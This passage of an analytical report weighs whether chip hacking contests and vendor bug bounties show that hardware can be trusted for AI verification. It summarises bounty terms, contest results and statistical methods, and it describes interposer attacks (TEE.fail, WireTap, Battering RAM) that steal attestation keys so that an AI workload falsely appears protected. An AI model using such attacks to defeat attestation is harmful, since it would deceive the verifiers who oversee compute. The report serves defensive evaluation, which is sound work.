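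Specialists with a well-equipped laboratory can be faster. Tropic Square, which makes the TROPIC01 security chip, invited wallet maker Ledger's Donjon team to audit the chip in December 2025, and the team disclosed a successful laser attack in late January 2026.

Researchers also keep looking for flaws after a contest ends. Hackaday's *Laser Your Way Into Debug Mode On The RP2350* (2026) reports that the same Ledger team used a laser to switch the RP2350's debug features back on and read the secret from the 2024 challenge. Hackaday doesn't say whether the chip was the original or the repaired version, so it's unclear whether the repairs failed.

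### The second challenge

When Raspberry Pi released the A4 chip, it also offered $20,000 for a practical side-channel attack on its AES software, which decrypts a device's firmware when the device starts. The software splits secret values into several shares and shuffles the order of its operations, so the same step doesn't always appear at the same point in a trace.

This prize has been much harder to win. Raspberry Pi first extended the deadline to the end of 2025. After almost six months without a winner, it made the target easier to attack (Raspberry Pi, *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2*, 2026). It turned off the shuffling, removed the random variation in timing and supplied an emulation for people without measuring equipment. It also invited entrants to report a partial leak before they had a complete attack. It moved the deadline to 30 April 2026 and then to 31 October, which will make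 this contest about three times as long as the first.

When nobody is winning a contest, the organizers can learn more by weakening the target. If someone breaks the easier version, the designers learn that the shares are not enough on their own, and if nobody does, the full version has some margin. This also avoids a problem with the first challenge, in which the designers could not tell how close anyone was after a month with no reported break.

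The AES software does leak some information. Raspberry Pi's own team could tell a key of all zeros from a key of all ones, but could not use this to narrow down an unknown key by much. Someone with more traces or a better model might. One reader commented that the bounty was "way too low" to attract people with the necessary skills, which is hard to judge without a count of serious entrants.

The scope is also much narrower than in 2024. The prize is for recovering the AES key through side channels, but an attacker who can read the key directly from the chip's memory doesn't need them. If nobody wins, that would be evidence that the AES software resists side-channel attacks, but not that the firmware it protects is safe.

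### Contests on recorded traces

Some organisers make the measurements themselves and give all contestants the same traces. MITRE's *Post-Quantum Cryptography Side-Channel Analysis Challenge*, part of a student competition, offered 250 bonus points for extracting private keys from two sets of power traces. Both sets came from hardware running ML-KEM, a key exchange method that should withstand quantum computers.

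This format lets students compete without a laboratory and makes results easy to compare because everyone starts from the same data. It also limits what a failure can prove, since a team that can't find the key in a fixed set of traces might have found it with ten times as many or with a better-placed probe. The smallest number of traces any team needed is more useful than a list of winners, because a designer can compare it with how often a real device uses its key.

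The WhibOx contest resembles these challenges but tests software instead of chips. According to Paria and colleagues, developers submit software with a secret key hidden inside, and attackers download it and try to recover the key. The attackers can pause the program and inspect every step without an oscilloscope, so their success is weak evidence of how well a physical chip protects a key.

### A prize that proved less than its sponsor claimed

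A sponsor can also overstate the significance of a winning entry. In one example from quantum computing, the hardware was the attacker's tool rather than the target. In April 2026, Project Eleven, which sells protection against quantum attacks, paid Giancarlo Lelli one bitcoin for breaking a 15-bit cryptographic key on a quantum computer, and called this the largest public demonstration of the kind of attack that threatens Bitcoin (Project Eleven, 2026).

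Critics soon showed that the quantum computer may have contributed nothing. Protos' *Project Eleven paid a quantum prize for a random number generator* describes how the researcher Yuval Adam replaced it with a laptop's random number generator and still recovered the key, in a comparable number of attempts. The program checked each output with an ordinary computer and kept any that worked. A 15-bit key has only 32,767 possible values. If each random output tests one value, the chance of finding the key after *m* outputs is

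1 − (1 − 1/32,767)*ᵐ*

which reaches 95% at about 98,000 outputs. Lelli's own notes acknowledged that noise alone could find the key if the number of outputs was large enough.

Project Eleven's chief executive, Alex Pruden, replied that the result was "incremental progress in a noisy, early field" and complained that critics were moving the goalposts. The first point is a reasonable defence of a small experiment, but it is much weaker than the claim in the press release. The company also designed the prize and chose the judges, and it sells a remedy for the threat that the prize publicised.

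The judges could have caught the problem by asking for a control run of the same program with random numbers in place of the quantum computer. Chip contests need a similar precaution when entrants know the secret in advance, as they did in the RP2350 challenge. The organisers can lock a fresh chip with a secret that only they know and ask the entrant to read it.

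## Vendors' standing bounties, and the attacks that came from outside them

Unlike Raspberry Pi's challenges, which had deadlines, the large chip makers' standing bounties stay open for years. They cover products already on sale and come with a list of rewards. But Intel and AMD don't pay for attacks that require opening the computer's case, and in autumn 2025 university researchers used such attacks to steal keys that servers use to sign attestations. With such a key, an attacker can make an AI workload on NVIDIA chips look protected when it isn't.

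### What the vendors pay

Vendors usually grade a flaw's severity on CVSS, a standard scale from 0 to 10. Intel and AMD pay more for severe flaws, and more for hardware flaws than for equally severe flaws in firmware or software.

| Vendor | Date of terms | Highest hardware award | Highest firmware award | Physical attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | April 2026 | $100,000 | $30,000 | Excluded if the attacker opens the case; excluded for all firmware flaws |
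| AMD | April 2026 | $30,000 | $15,000 | Excluded if the attacker opens the case |
| NVIDIA | Late 2026 | None in the public terms | None in the public terms | Excluded |
| Apple | October 2025 | No separate rate; $2 million for a complete remote attack | No separate rate | Up to $500,000 for an attack on a locked device |
| Google | November 2019 | $1 million for a remote attack that also breaks the Titan M chip | – | – |
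| Microsoft | June–August 2020 | $100,000 for breaking the most protected parts of Azure Sphere | – | Excluded |

A dash means no figure was found. The Google and Microsoft rows show older offers for one security chip and one device platform, respectively, so they may not match what either company pays in 2026.

Intel pays up to $100,000 for a critical hardware flaw, up to $30,000 for a high-severity one and up to $5,000 for a medium-severity one. It decides each award case by case and pays only the first person to report a flaw.

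SecurityBrief UK reported the same maximums for hardware and firmware in 2018, so inflation has since reduced their real value. Intel has twice offered more for a limited period. Until the end of 2018, it offered up to $250,000 for side-channel attacks that work through software, such as Meltdown and Spectre, SecurityWeek reported. From May 2021 to May 2022, Intel's *Bug Bounty Bonus* raised the limit to $150,000 for flaws in some of its cheaper processors.

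Actual payments were much lower than the ceilings, at least in the early years. By early 2018 Intel had paid $93,000 at an average of $5,000, or about 19 awards. Intel's *Sophisticated Systems to Address Security Vulnerabilities* reports more than 350 researchers since 2018 and "millions in bounties", but gives no exact total. A total of $5 million, for example, would average about $14,000 per researcher.

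The bounty brings in most of the flaws that outsiders report to Intel. It accounted for 97 of the 113 reported in 2021, according to ITPro's *Intel expands its bug bounty program with Project Circuit Breaker*. But Baker and colleagues cite Intel's own report that its staff found all 21 of the hardware flaws it counted in 2024. Intel's engineers have the design files and may have found them first. Outsiders also need more time and equipment to find a hardware flaw than a software flaw, and the bounty excludes some of the attacks they might try.

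AMD pays bounties only for flaws in the products it lists. In April 2026 the list included its two latest generations of EPYC server processors, several laptop and desktop chips and a family of gaming graphics cards. It didn't include the Instinct accelerators, AMD's data centre AI chips. A researcher can still report a flaw in an Instinct chip, but AMD doesn't pay for it.

Intel and AMD both require researchers to supply their own hardware. This matters little for a $300 desktop processor, but it keeps most individuals from testing servers.

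Apple bases its awards on what an attack achieves, whichever part of the system contains the flaw. In October 2025, it announced that it was doubling its top award to $2 million, for a remote attack that needs no action by the user. Bonuses can raise that to more than $5 million. It also doubled the award for breaking into a locked device that the attacker is holding, from $250,000 to $500,000. Such an attacker might be a thief, or a police force with a suspect's phone.

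Apple has paid over $35 million to more than 800 researchers since 2020, an average of roughly $44,000 each. This total covers all its products, and Apple doesn't separate hardware from software. In 2025 it also offered rewards for attacks on Private Cloud Compute, the servers that process AI requests from Apple devices. It offered $1 million for a remote attack that runs the attacker's own code on those servers, and $250,000 for one that only reads users' requests. These are the closest published prices to what an attack on an AI verification system might be worth, although the offer assumes that Apple runs the servers honestly.

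### Two statements about bounties from 2025

In July 2025, Baker and colleagues cited the limits of vendors' bounties as evidence that AI chips don't get enough outside testing. They quoted NVIDIA's statement that it had no bug bounty, and added that companies with bounties "rarely offer more than $100,000", even for the worst hardware flaws.

NVIDIA's statement is now out of date. In the same month, *Intigriti teams with NVIDIA to launch bug bounty and vulnerability disclosure program* (Barlow, 2025) announced two private bounties for invited researchers and a programme that accepts reports on all NVIDIA's products without paying for them. Intigriti runs bounties for other companies, including Intel and AMD. NVIDIA has since opened a public bounty too, although it still stated on a UK web page in August 2026 that it had no bounty.

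However, the public bounty covers only software. NVIDIA pays $150 to $15,000 for flaws in the Container Toolkit, which lets isolated programs use a GPU, and the CUDA Toolkit, which is for writing programs that run on one. Someone who finds a flaw in the GPU itself can report it through the unpaid programme, which offers public credit. One of the private bounties was to cover "core AI elements", but Barlow doesn't specify whether these include hardware. So a narrower version of the 2025 statement still holds: NVIDIA publicly offers no money for flaws in the hardware or firmware of an AI chip.

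The software bounty also does little to test what a chip's owner could do. For the CUDA Toolkit, NVIDIA wants proof that a flaw gives an attacker more privileges than they started with. For the Container Toolkit, it rejects reports that assume the attacker already controls the software that starts containers, reasoning that such an attacker gains nothing new. These rules make sense for protecting one cloud customer from another, but a chip's owner has all these privileges from the start.

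Even if NVIDIA extended its current bounties to hardware, they would attract few people. Baker and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000, so a researcher who ruined one chip would lose twice the maximum award.

The statement about $100,000 is more accurate. Intel's maximum bounty is $100,000, AMD's is less than a third of that, and NVIDIA's is zero. Apple is the main exception, but its largest awards require a complete attack, usually made from several flaws, most of which are probably in software. An isolated hardware flaw would earn less. The statement was still true of these published terms in 2026 for the processors and accelerators in AI data centres.

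### Awards for security chips: Titan M and Azure Sphere

A secure element is a small, separate chip that mainly stores keys and checks other software. It is more like the simple, dedicated hardware that some AI verification proposals call for than a large processor is. Google and Microsoft have both offered large sums for attacks on hardware of this kind.

Titan M was the secure element in several of Google's Pixel phones. In November 2019 Google offered $1 million for a remote attack that took over a phone, survived a restart and compromised Titan M. In 2022 researchers at the French security company Quarkslab published an attack on the chip. It let someone who already controlled the phone's main software run their own code on Titan M and extract keys that the chip was supposed to keep from that software. Google paid Quarkslab $75,000.

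The $75,000 bounty was 7.5% of the advertised maximum, because the attack didn't include a way into the phone from outside. A phone's user is safe from such an attack until somebody gets in. This protection matters much less when the attacker owns the device, so for AI verification the attack is nearly as alarming as a $1 million one would have been.

Microsoft's Azure Sphere is a platform for internet-connected devices such as industrial sensors. It combines a chip containing a hardware root of trust called Pluton, an operating system and a cloud service that updates the devices. From June to August 2020, Microsoft invited researchers to attack it, and gave them development boards and direct contact with its engineers. Microsoft reported these results in October 2020:

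- researchers admitted: 70, from 21 countries
- reports submitted: 40, of which 30 led to improvements
- reports that earned a bounty: 16
- total paid: $374,300
- average award: $374,300 ÷ 16 ≈ $23,400
- largest award: $48,000

The top prizes were $100,000 each, for running code on Pluton or in Secure World, the most protected part of the main processor's software. No award exceeded $48,000, so nobody won either prize. Researchers did find serious flaws in the layers above, and Microsoft learned a lot for perhaps two engineers' annual salaries.

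The results are also more informative about Azure Sphere than DARPA's are about its processors, because Microsoft disclosed what it paid and gave a fairly small group good access. But Microsoft excluded physical attacks, so the unclaimed prizes are no evidence of whether attackers like those who broke the RP2350 could break Azure Sphere.

### Terms that keep researchers quiet

Intel, AMD and NVIDIA all require bounty participants to keep a flaw secret until the company agrees to publication. Some delay is reasonable, since a vendor needs time to prepare a fix before criminals learn of the flaw.

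AMD's rules go further and forbid participants to disclose their findings without its consent, even if AMD decides that the report is out of scope or earns no bounty. A researcher who submitted a physical attack on an EPYC server could therefore receive nothing and still lose the right to publish without AMD's consent.

In 2026, SC Media reported a scope dispute over a flaw in AMD's automatic updater, which is ordinary software. The flaw let an attacker positioned on the network run code on a user's machine. AMD fixed it but reportedly refused to pay the researcher who found it a $10,000 bounty, because the bounty program excluded attacks from that position. By then, the researcher had waited 124 days to publish, compared with the customary 90.

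University researchers' careers depend on publishing. If a bounty won't pay for a physical attack and might stop them from publishing it, they are likely to notify the vendor directly and submit a paper to a conference. The attack then becomes public but doesn't appear in the vendor's bounty statistics.

### Attacks on protected areas in servers

Trusted execution environments are the most relevant target for AI verification because they combine protected memory with attestation. Three kinds are common in data centres. Intel's SGX protects part of a program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect an entire virtual machine, a simulated computer that a customer rents on a shared server. All three encrypt the data the processor stores in the server's memory modules.

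In autumn 2025, university groups published three attacks on this encrypted memory. Each used an interposer, a small circuit that sits between a memory module and its slot. A group from KU Leuven, Birmingham and Durham built Battering RAM, and researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue built WireTap and then TEE.fail.

| Attack | Target | Equipment cost | What was lost | Vendor's response | In bounty scope? |
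|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | About $50 | Secrecy of SGX memory; reliability of SEV-SNP attestation | Outside the threat model | No |
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | SGX attestation key | Outside the threat model | No |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Encryption keys and, in some cases, attestation keys | Outside the threat model | No |
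| Attack on AMD's security processor (fixes from December 2025) | AMD SEV-SNP | – | Possibly full control of the security processor | Outside the threat model, but AMD issued fixes | Probably not |
| Microcode signature flaw (2025) | AMD SEV-SNP | None | Control over which microcode the processor runs | AMD issued fixes | Probably |

The last column is based on the bounty terms as of April 2026, which may have differed slightly when the researchers made their discoveries. Intel and AMD both exclude attacks that require opening the server, which an attacker has to do to install an interposer.

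TEE.fail is the most serious of the three interposer attacks because it works on DDR5, the current generation of server memory, and against the latest protections. The researchers reported on their website that in some cases they had taken attestation keys from "fully updated machines in trusted status" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). A customer who checked such a machine through attestation would have found nothing wrong.

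The low cost also surprised people. Earlier research had estimated that equipment for observing memory traffic cost about $170,000, at least 170 times what the TEE.fail group spent. Anyone who relied on that estimate would have ruled out universities and most companies as attackers. The RP2350 challenge similarly led Raspberry Pi to lower its estimate of the cost of laser attacks.

TEE.fail also requires the attacker to control the kernel, the core of the server's operating system, as Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) notes. This is a real obstacle for an outsider who sneaks into a data centre, but the server's owner installs the kernel and so already meets the condition.

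AMD's security processor, a small processor inside the main chip, manages SEV-SNP and its keys. According to AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, an attacker with physical access might be able to run their own code on it. AMD considered this outside its threat model too, but issued new firmware for several generations of EPYC processors. The Hacker News reported that AMD planned no fix for TEE.fail. AMD probably treated the two differently because firmware could solve the first problem, while TEE.fail results from how the hardware encrypts memory.

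Google's researchers, who were outside AMD, did not need to use special equipment or open a server to find the microcode flaw. Microcode is the low-level code that determines how a processor carries out its instructions, and AMD's processors should accept only microcode that AMD has signed. Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, lists Google's discovery in February 2025 that the signature check used an insecure hash, which let attackers load their own microcode. The blog also lists CacheWarp, a 2023 attack that was the first to defeat SEV-SNP's integrity protection using software alone, and HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted the weights of AI models from protected memory.

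Standing bounties cover many attacks of this type. Intel's terms generally accept attacks by a malicious kernel, so researchers can act as a dishonest operator as long as they use only software. This is a meaningful test of the software half of what an owner can do. Many people are looking for flaws in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies, and they keep finding them. According to an Intel report cited by Baker and colleagues, 55 became known in 2024.

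### How the attacks reached NVIDIA's chips

NVIDIA's GPUs can attest to their own state, but they rely on a central processor from Intel or AMD to load the program and data. For confidential computing, that processor must handle both in a protected area of its own. A remote party therefore needs assurance that the GPU is genuine and in its protected mode, and that the software controlling it is what the operator claims.

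TEE.fail undermines the second assurance. With a key from an Intel or AMD processor, an attacker can sign a false statement that a workload is running in a protected area. The remote party sees valid signatures from the processor and a genuine GPU, and concludes that the workload is protected. In fact, the AI workload is running "without any TEE protections", as SecurityWeek puts it, and the operator can read or change it.

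A record of which model ran on which data depends on the software that controls the GPU, as well as on the GPU itself. Losing the processor's attestation is therefore enough to make the record unreliable, even though the researchers didn't extract a key from an NVIDIA chip and the attack reveals no flaw in the GPU's circuits.

No vendor's bounty would have paid for this result. Intel and AMD exclude attacks that use an interposer. NVIDIA excludes physical attacks, doesn't pay for hardware flaws, and could fairly reply that the stolen key belonged to another company's product. Each company's bounty covers only its own product, but a verifier has to trust the whole server. A bounty on the whole server would need a sponsor responsible for all of it, such as a cloud provider or the verifier itself.

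### The case for excluding physical attacks

Vendors have sensible reasons for leaving physical attacks out. The typical buyer of confidential computing is a company that rents servers from a large cloud provider. It worries about hackers, other customers on the same machine and perhaps a careless or dishonest administrator. The provider keeps its servers in guarded buildings and would lose its business if customers learned that its staff had put interposers in the servers. Intel reasoned the same way in its response to WireTap and advised running servers in physically secure places.

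Physical attacks are also hard to carry out at scale. An attacker with an interposer has to visit each server, while a software flaw can affect millions of machines within a day. Apple says the only system-level attacks it sees on phones in practice come from spyware that costs millions of dollars to develop. It limits awards to flaws that could become "a real-world threat to users", so it spends its money on the attacks its customers are most likely to face.

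Better protection would also mean giving up capacity and performance. The original SGX checked its memory much more strictly and would have been far harder to attack with an interposer. But it could protect only 128 megabytes at first, too little for a large database, let alone a language model. Intel dropped the strict checks in the server version, which can protect up to 512 gigabytes per processor. One hardware security expert told Baker and colleagues that it is "very difficult" to convince companies to give up performance for security. Intel's choice was probably right for a customer in a guarded data centre.

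A bounty can set a price only for unexpected flaws, so paying for interposer attacks might achieve little. Intel and AMD already know that their memory encryption doesn't stop these attacks, and further demonstrations would not help their engineers much more than the first did.

### Why the case fails when the operator is the suspect

All these arguments assume that whoever controls the building is on the customer's side. In AI verification, the party being checked employs the guards, who will keep strangers away from the servers but let in the technician with the interposer. The threat to the provider's reputation also disappears if the provider and the government are cheating together.

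Scale is less of an obstacle too. Suppose that an owner wants to misuse 8,000 GPUs, which at eight per server means 1,000 servers. Schneier on Security quotes three minutes for the TEE.fail attack:

- labour: 1,000 × 3 minutes = 50 hours
- equipment, with a separate $1,000 device for every server: $1 million
- value of the GPUs at $30,000 each: $240 million

The three-minute estimate is probably optimistic, and some servers would need repeated attempts. But even at an hour per server, ten technicians could finish in two and a half weeks, for well under 1% of what the GPUs cost. If the verifier doesn't check that each server signs with its own key, stealing one key might be enough.

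Some blockchain networks have already run into this problem. They let strangers operate their computers and rely on SGX attestation to keep them honest, although these operators have physical access to the machines and can make money by cheating. WireTap showed that a stolen key broke the protections of several such networks. The threat is therefore not limited to hostile governments.

Under the heading "Owner-Attacker & Physical Access Attacks", Intel's bounty terms exclude firmware flaws that an attacker can exploit only with physical access. Years of bounty results on Intel's firmware therefore contain almost no information about the kind of attacker that an AI verifier is concerned about.

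A verifier could try to make the vendors' assumption true again. Baker and colleagues suggest countering physical attacks with monitoring, such as tamper-evident security cameras. If the verifier installed its own cameras and seals, an interposer attack would be hard to carry out unnoticed, and the vendors' bounties would become more relevant evidence. But an owner who expected an agreement could open a server, steal its keys and close it again before the seals went on, so the verifier would also need the servers to create new attestation keys after sealing.

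## What a count of flaws, or an unclaimed prize, can prove

An organiser who ends an exercise with ten accepted reports knows that the design had at least ten flaws, but not how many are left. Since the 1970s, software engineers have developed ways to estimate how many flaws a test missed. More recently, economists have tried to infer from a bounty what it costs to find a flaw. Both approaches need data that few organisers of hardware exercises publish.

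### Error seeding

In 1972 Harlan Mills of IBM proposed measuring a test by planting errors in the program, a method he called error seeding. One member of the team inserts a known number of errors, and the others find as many errors as they can. According to *Software Quality*, Mills assumed that testers find the same share of the native errors as of the planted ones. If they find *s* of *S* planted flaws, their detection rate is *s*/*S*. If they also find *n* native flaws, the estimated number of native flaws in all is

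*n* ÷ (*s*/*S*) = *nS*/*s*

Cameron (2013), in *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, says the detection rate holds only if the planted flaws resemble real ones. He also describes planting them without telling the testers. Hack@DAC's competitors know that flaws have been planted, which probably raises their detection rate.

In 2018 they found 10 of the 21 planted flaws and reported ten native ones:

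- detection rate: 10 ÷ 21 ≈ 48%
- native flaws in all: 10 × 21 ÷ 10 = 21
- native flaws not yet found: 21 − 10 = 11

(The published table credits competitors with only nine of the native flaws, which would give a total of 19.)

Twenty-one planted flaws are a small sample. If competitors had the same chance of finding each one, independently of the others, the 95% confidence interval for that chance would run from about 28% to 68%. The estimated number of native flaws would then be between 15 and 35. Even this range is probably too narrow, because the organisers put five of the flaws in and around one password checker, so a team that skipped that code missed all five.

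Suppose that a verifier wants to apply the 48% to a new design, which it expects to hold five flaws. The five is only for illustration. If the number of flaws follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent rare events, then the number that the test misses does too. Its mean is

5 × (1 − 10/21) ≈ 2.6

and the chance that no flaw remains is *e*^(−2.6), or about 7%. Across the confidence interval, this chance runs from roughly 3% to 20%. For a 95% chance that nothing remained, the test would have to find 99% of the flaws. To demonstrate a rate that high, the organisers would need to plant about 300 flaws and see the competitors find every one.

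In this model, the number of flaws the test finds has no bearing on the number it misses. Even if competitors found nothing, the model would still estimate that 2.6 flaws remain. In practice, a verifier who saw no finds would reasonably start to doubt the original estimate of five flaws. But how far to lower that estimate depends on how good the original evidence for it was, and a hacking competition doesn't supply that evidence.

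### Flaws that are harder to find

The 7% is probably too optimistic, because flaws that survive a chip maker's own review are likely harder to find than planted ones.

Suppose that half of a design's five flaws are easy, with a 90% chance of discovery in each test, and half are hard, with a 5% chance. The average is 47.5%, almost the same as the Hack@DAC rate. The expected number of flaws that remain is:

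| Number of tests | If every flaw has a 47.5% chance | If half are easy and half are hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 2.0 |

After one test, the two designs look the same. But nearly all the flaws left in the mixed design are hard to find, so another test of the same quality would find only 13% of them. If a chip maker has already done one review that good, a verifier should assume the next test will find about 13% of the remaining flaws, not 48%. Repeating the test with similar people and methods would then add very little.

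Some versions of error seeding sort flaws by difficulty and estimate each group separately. To use these, organisers have to plant some flaws that are as hard to find as the ones a maker's review misses. Hack@DAC 2018, for example, gives no detection rate for flaws that depend on timing or cache state.

### Overlap between finders

Organisers who plant nothing can still learn from duplicate reports. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and counting the marked fish in a later catch. This is called capture-recapture. With flaws, two teams search the same design separately. If team A finds *a* flaws, team B finds *b*, and *c* flaws appear on both lists, then A found *c* of B's *b* flaws. Taking *c*/*b* as A's detection rate, the estimated total is

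*a* ÷ (*c*/*b*) = *ab*/*c*

This estimate assumes that the teams work independently, that all flaws are equally easy to find, and that nobody changes the design in between. If both teams use similar methods, they find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones, so the overlap is large and the estimate is too low. This problem grows if most participants use the same few language models. Teams with very different methods overlap less than chance would predict, which makes the estimate too high.

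The 2018 design allows a check of the formula, since the number of planted flaws is known. In Dessouky and colleagues' table, competitors found 10 of the 21 flaws, formal verification caught 9, and only 3 were on both lists. Formal verification caught a reset that wrongly cleared a lock register, for example, while competitors caught a password written directly into the code. The formula gives 10 × 9 ÷ 3 = 30 flaws, which is nine too many. This isn't a fair trial of the formula, because the researchers who ran the formal tool already knew where the flaws were. But an overestimate is what one would expect when people and a formal tool search the same code.

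### How quickly the finds dry up

Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, argued for using statistics to decide when to stop testing a program. One common tool is a discovery curve, which plots the number of distinct flaws found against the effort spent. In the simplest model, each hour of work finds a fixed share of the flaws that remain, so new finds become rarer. If testers find *a* flaws in the first half of an exercise and *b* in the second half, the number still left is

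*b*² ÷ (*a* − *b*)

If hunters find eight flaws in the first half of a search and four in the second, the counts suggest that four remain (4² ÷ (8 − 4) = 4). This estimate assumes that effort and skill are the same in both halves, that all the flaws are equally hard to find, and that repairs don't add new ones. It also requires the dates when hunters found the flaws, since some wait before they report.

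FETT does not fit this model, because it apparently had no successes in the first half and ten in the second, and the formula then gives minus ten flaws. Participants probably spent the first weeks learning how the processors worked, and would probably have found more flaws if the bounty had stayed open. The first RP2350 challenge had a similar pattern.

Attackers also look for inputs that no normal user would send. Musa and Ackerman wanted testers to focus more on how people use a program and less on how its code is structured. That is sensible for estimating how often a telephone exchange will fail, but it can miss these inputs. Hamlet's theory of testing doesn't depend on typical use. It gives the number of test points needed to guarantee, with a given probability, that a program is correct. Even so, a small remaining chance of error matters more when someone is searching for the error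 on purpose.

### What FETT would have had to publish

There is no reason to expect that FETT's participants found 48% of the processors' flaws, so the ten they found don't imply a total of 21. The 48% comes from people who read source code for eight hours, while FETT's participants attacked running systems for three months.

DARPA published the total hours, the number of researchers and the number of valid flaws. For a capture-recapture estimate, it would also have had to publish the duplicate reports. The leading researcher apparently found six of the ten flaws, and other people found the other four. Suppose that those other people also found some of the leader's six:

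- one duplicate: 6 × 5 ÷ 1 = 30 flaws in all, of which 20 remain
- four duplicates: 6 × 8 ÷ 4 = 12 flaws in all, of which 2 remain

DARPA would have announced ten flaws in either case. Duplicate reports are hard to collect because bounties such as Intel's pay only the first person to report a flaw, so a hunter who suspects somebody else was faster has little reason to write one. A small fee for duplicates would solve this fairly cheaply.

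If DARPA had published the date of each find, readers could have plotted the number of flaws found in each processor over time. They would also have needed the hours spent on each target, since a processor that nobody attacked for long would have a flat curve however many flaws it had. DARPA could also have planted a few flaws in the protective hardware itself and measured what share of them participants found.

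### The bounty as a price

An unclaimed bounty gives no useful count of flaws, but the size of the prize may still indicate how much an attack costs. *How to Buy Better Testing* (Schechter, 2002) proposed a market for software that uses rewards in this way. *Bug Auctions* (Ozment, 2004) describes it as a market in which a producer offers any tester who finds a flaw a reward that varies over time. If the reward rises until somebody claims it, the final price approximates the lowest cost at which any willing tester can find a flaw. A product whose reward reaches $50,000 before anyone claims it is probably harder to break than one whose reward is claimed at $5,000.

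Ozment argued that this market is best understood as an auction. A tester who has found a flaw can wait for a higher reward, but risks losing it to a rival who reports the flaw first. The more rivals there are, the sooner testers report and the closer the reward comes to their costs.

Hardware bounties usually offer a fixed prize instead. A hunter who cares only about money will enter if

*p* × *V* > *c*

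where *p* is the chance of winning, *V* is the prize and *c* is the cost of trying, including labour. With a prize of $20,000 and a 10% chance of winning it, the attempt is worth $2,000. If nobody enters, this shows only that hunters expected the attempt to cost more than about $2,000, which is 20 hours of work at $100 an hour. To show in the same way that an attack costs more than $10 million, the organiser would have to offer $100 million.

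A prize may also go unclaimed because people tried and failed. If ten hunters each have an independent 10% chance of success, all ten will fail about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). An unclaimed prize can therefore mean that nobody tried or that several capable people were unlucky, and these imply different things about the chip. Organisers could help distinguish these cases by publishing the number of serious attempts.

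Rivals also reduce the expected value of a prize. The RP2350 rules promised a single award, and four people succeeded. For a hunter who was certain of success but expected three equally strong rivals to succeed too, the $20,000 prize would have been worth $5,000.

The formula can also underestimate what hunters are willing to spend. Marius Muench called his RP2350 attack a multi-month project. Two months of full-time work at $100 an hour comes to about $32,000, more than the prize. He and the other winners also got a conference paper and a good deal of recognition. A contest that specialists respect is therefore better evidence than its prize money suggests, although it's hard to say by how much.

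### Other reasons for an unclaimed prize

The price argument assumes that capable people know about the offer and are allowed to accept it. Many don't follow bounties, and the rules exclude others, as Raspberry Pi's did. An unclaimed prize is therefore evidence only about the potential attackers who were eligible and interested.

A hunter who finds a flaw may earn more by using it elsewhere than by claiming the prize. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, an economic model of bounties, treats participants as potential enemies who might, for example, profit by attacking the company directly. The prize then has to exceed the flaw's value to its finder, as well as cover the cost of the search. The model also includes the company's own search for flaws, which leaves fewer for outsiders to find, so a lack of reports can mean that the company has already found many of the flaws itself.

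Bounty programs can't reliably outbid rival buyers by raising the prize. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street* says that buyers who want flaws for attacks can outspend those who want to fix them. HackerOne runs bounties for other companies, so it isn't a neutral source, but this claim hardly helps its business. In 2014 the security analyst Dan Geer proposed that the government buy every flaw at a six-figure price and pass it to the vendor. Geer acknowledged that this would work only if flaws are scarce. If a chip has three hundred flaws, attackers can still find one that the government hasn't bought.

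Katie Moussouris, then at HackerOne, and researchers from MIT and Harvard studied the market for undisclosed flaws. BizTech's *Bug Bounties Aren't Always the Best Solution for Software Vulnerabilities* (2015) reports their conclusion that bounties have limited effectiveness in finding flaws and that price alone doesn't determine the market. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Bounty programs could swat more bugs with better tools*, Moussouris cautioned that very high prices would draw hunters to easy flaws in new products rather than to older products that many people rely on, and would tempt a vendor's engineers to resign and sell what they know. The second problem would be serious for AI chips, since few people outside the maker understand the design.

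Some people who find a flaw keep it secret, and outsiders can't tell a laboratory that has secretly broken a chip from one that has failed. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026) argues that private buyers pay for stealth, exclusive use and good timing, which a public bounty can't offer. It predicts that AI tools will make ordinary flaws cheaper to find and send more of them to bounties, while complete and reliable attacks keep their value on private markets. If so, bounty reports may increase while the supply of serious secret attacks stays steady.

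### What happens when payouts rise

The best recent data on payouts come from Google, which raised some of its bounties in July 2024. The largest increase tripled the reward. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025) compares reports from before and after the change. Help Net Security's *How to get better results from bug bounty programs without wasting money* (2025) summarises the finding as "larger rewards worked" for the most severe flaws.

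This supports the price argument, since hunters put in more effort when the pay was better. It also suggests that serious flaws went unreported under the old rewards, so few reports before July 2024 would have been poor evidence that Google's products were secure. Comparing two periods can't fully separate the effect of money from other changes, such as better AI tools. The study also covers only software and online services, where a hunter needs just a computer. A higher prize may attract fewer new people to hardware, because they also need equipment and chips they can destroy.

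The same study warns against counting reports. Google's engineers review every submission, and most don't lead to a bug in a product. An organiser who announces a thousand submissions may have received only a few useful ones. For searches that use AI, *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* recommends publishing the number of reports submitted and the engineering effort behind the tool, so that readers can judge how much work the search took.

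Headcounts have a similar weakness, because a few people find most of the flaws, and even they don't earn much. The security consultancy Trail of Bits' *On Bounties and Boffins* (2019) puts the average for the top 1% of bounty hunters at 1.17 bugs a month and $16,544 a year, or roughly $1,200 per bug. It concludes that most of them are probably professionals who hunt bounties on the side, specialise in a few kinds of flaw and run scanners whenever a new bounty opens. Trail of Bits sells security reviews that compete with bounties, but the figures are plausible. If they apply to hardware at all, a bounty with hundreds of participants may get a few evenings of work from each person who could break the chip.

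### The attack-potential scale

Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of products, rates an attack by the effort it requires. The evaluation method in Common Criteria (2022) awards points for elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the product, window of opportunity and equipment. The window of opportunity covers how long the attacker needs access and how many samples. The total gives the attack potential:

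- 0–9: Basic
- 10–13: Enhanced-Basic
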